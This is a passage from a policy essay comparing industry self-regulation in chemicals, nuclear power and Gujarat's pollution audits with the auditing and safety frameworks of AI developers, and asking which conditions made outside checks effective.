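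Companies that joined the programme polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, and they did not catch up. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, while members' rate rose by about two. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

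The comparison could be misleading if companies joined because they found it unusually hard to reduce pollution. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant. So they were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the problem differently. A company might join because of political pressure over its plant in New Jersey, and its Louisiana plant would then become a member too. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, so the Louisiana plant gives a fairer picture of what membership does. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to plant size, and in several versions of the analysis membership increased it.

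#### Adding outside certification

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, and every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has written that his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise. But later studies found no clear effect from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

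Certification may have brought a small improvement that these results missed, because emissions and accidents vary so much. But a plausible reason for a weak effect is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, and a plant could have one in perfect order while polluting as much as before. The association modelled the certificate on ISO 14001, an environmental standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI.

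The evidence on ISO 14001 itself is more favourable. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reviews that research and singles out two careful comparisons in which certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Certification may do more for companies that already want to improve. Companies choose to seek ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care required certification of every member, including reluctant ones.

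By the time auditors began checking Responsible Care's practices, the law also required many of them. Laws covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to the draft.

### Nuclear operators and one another's accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than 100 interviews, describes how an industry with appalling safety practices transformed itself.

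The book's title explains much of the operators' motivation. After Three Mile Island, each operator knew that an accident at another company's plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. They also shared the financial risk, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires every reactor owner to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. If 100 reactors had to cover $5 billion, the owner of the best-run reactor would owe $50 million for a mistake it had no part in. Even the best operators therefore had good reason to check how the worst were doing.

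The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know where a plant is likely to cut corners. Chief executives learn the results, which puts peer pressure on poor performers. The operators also own a mutual insurance company that considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating can cost an operator money even if nothing goes wrong.

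The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could rely mostly on persuasion because plant operators knew the NRC could step in if persuasion failed.

Rees considers INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. That judgment is harder to test than the findings on chemicals because every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its supervision after 1979, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of that change from INPO's.

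INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review relevant experience properly. INPO's report on the case was confidential, and the public learned of it after someone leaked it, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). Confidentiality encourages operators to be frank with inspectors, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the inspections.

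After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for oil companies. Claims Journal (2010) reported that any such body would come on top of strong federal regulation. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out obstacles that had troubled nuclear operators much less. Oil companies compete, so they would worry about antitrust law and inspectors seeing their trade secrets. Most nuclear operators at the time were regulated utilities that did not compete for customers, and they lost little by showing another utility how they ran a reactor.

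### Who pays the auditor? An experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits since 1996. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as a company does when it seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A typical audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but the measurements for a textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

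Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random, so that the two groups would be alike except for the reform. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the plants they picked, the researchers made four changes:

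- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor with a more lenient one.
- They paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid more to auditors whose readings came close to the engineers' and less to the least accurate.

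The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. Out of every 100 readings, the results were approximately these:

| | Plant hired its own auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56 | 62 |
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85 | 67 |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29 readings in 100 as legal, compared with about five in 100 under the reform. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully about the plants in the reformed group, so the problem was not simply that the old system attracted dishonest people.

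The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement explains this pattern, because truthful audits changed the behaviour of plants that had something to fear from them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

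The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reporting became more accurate when the bonus started, which suggests the bonus helped. But a fixed fee without repeat checks would probably have achieved little, because an auditor could take the fee and still write what the plant wanted. The reform also didn't make plants submit audits, and about 30% of plants in each group filed none, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. The experiment lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and engineers to start colluding.

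### Does AI have the conditions that made self-regulation work?

King lists three features of effective programmes: a threat from government or from campaign groups, a clear and impartial check on who complies, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The nuclear and Gujarat cases add details about who does the checking and why companies cooperate.

These programs differed in whether a credible penalty backed them. The NRC stood behind INPO, and Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's power, but Responsible Care had no such backing. The force of a compliance service depends on the law it serves. New York City's hiring law requires a real audit but does little to catch employers that skip it, much as Gujarat failed to pursue plants that filed nothing. Safety frameworks resembled Responsible Care until 2026, when California's SB 53 made it possible to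 punish a developer for breaking its own framework. A developer can still write itself an easy framework, just as a chemical company could set itself an easy target.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks a company's management routines, as certifiers for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did after 2005, so buyers should not expect the certificate alone to make an AI system less harmful. Bias audits and AIUC's simulated attacks are more like the pollution readings engineers took in Gujarat, because they measure what the system does. Developers' safety frameworks also rely on measurements, but mostly let the developer decide which results are good enough.

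In nearly every compliance service, the auditor's income depends on its findings, because the client picks the auditor and pays the fee. Accreditation is only a partial safeguard. Gujarat's auditors had official approval and could lose it for false reports, but they still misreported. Accreditation bodies could add the missing repeat checks by sending a second team, unannounced, to redo a fifth of a certifier's work. METR takes no fees for evaluations, but unlike Gujarat's assigned auditors, it needs the developer's consent for each review. Illinois's audits will resemble Gujarat's reformed system only if developers can't choose the auditor.

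Frontier developers have some reason to fear a rival's failure, because they partly share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. A catastrophe would hurt all of them, but they don't share the cost of smaller failures. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a worried customer could move to Anthropic, whereas a household in 1980 could not switch to a utility with a safer reactor. A mutual insurance fund, in which each developer paid part of the damage caused by any other, would give developers more reason to inspect one another. Today's AI insurance policies mostly cover firms that use or sell AI products, and competing insurers carry the risk.

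Nuclear operators let one another's engineers inspect their plants, but they have less to lose from openness than AI developers do. Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research, partly because rivals could have used it. AI developers with such concerns will not easily let one another's engineers into their laboratories. Inspection by a government or an independent body is more realistic, though it gives up the peers' inside knowledge.

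**A way to revise the rules together.** Chemical companies held thousands of meetings about Responsible Care, which shows that a forum by itself achieves little. AI companies help write ISO and European standards with others, but each developer revises its safety framework alone, so the others have no vote when it loosens a promise.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because US law had required factories to report their emissions since 1987. They wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of those industries, because no public register records how many applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects or how often a model helps someone plan an attack. Researchers also can't compare safety frameworks by counting the catastrophes they are meant to prevent, because none has happened.

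Gujarat's engineers also had a fixed limit, 150 milligrams per cubic metre for soot and dust from a boiler chimney, and they measured the same chimney with the same method as the auditor. Two teams testing whether an AI model can help build a weapon may get different answers because one tried harder. Even if they agree on the measurement, nobody has set a limit to compare it with. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence on the speed of research and disagreed about whether it called for a warning. A nuclear inspector also returns to broadly the same reactor two years later, while a developer may have replaced its best model several times by then.

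In one respect AI is easier to check than factory pollution, which changes from day to day, because a company can store a version of its software and let a second tester run exactly the same test on it. That makes hiring tools a promising place to copy Gujarat's approach. New York City could charge employers a fixed fee, assign the auditors itself and have somebody recalculate one impact ratio in five from the stored data. An auditor who picked favourable rows and reported 0.85 for a tool that scored 0.70 would run a serious risk of being caught. The city would still have to decide what to do when an auditor correctly reports 0.70.
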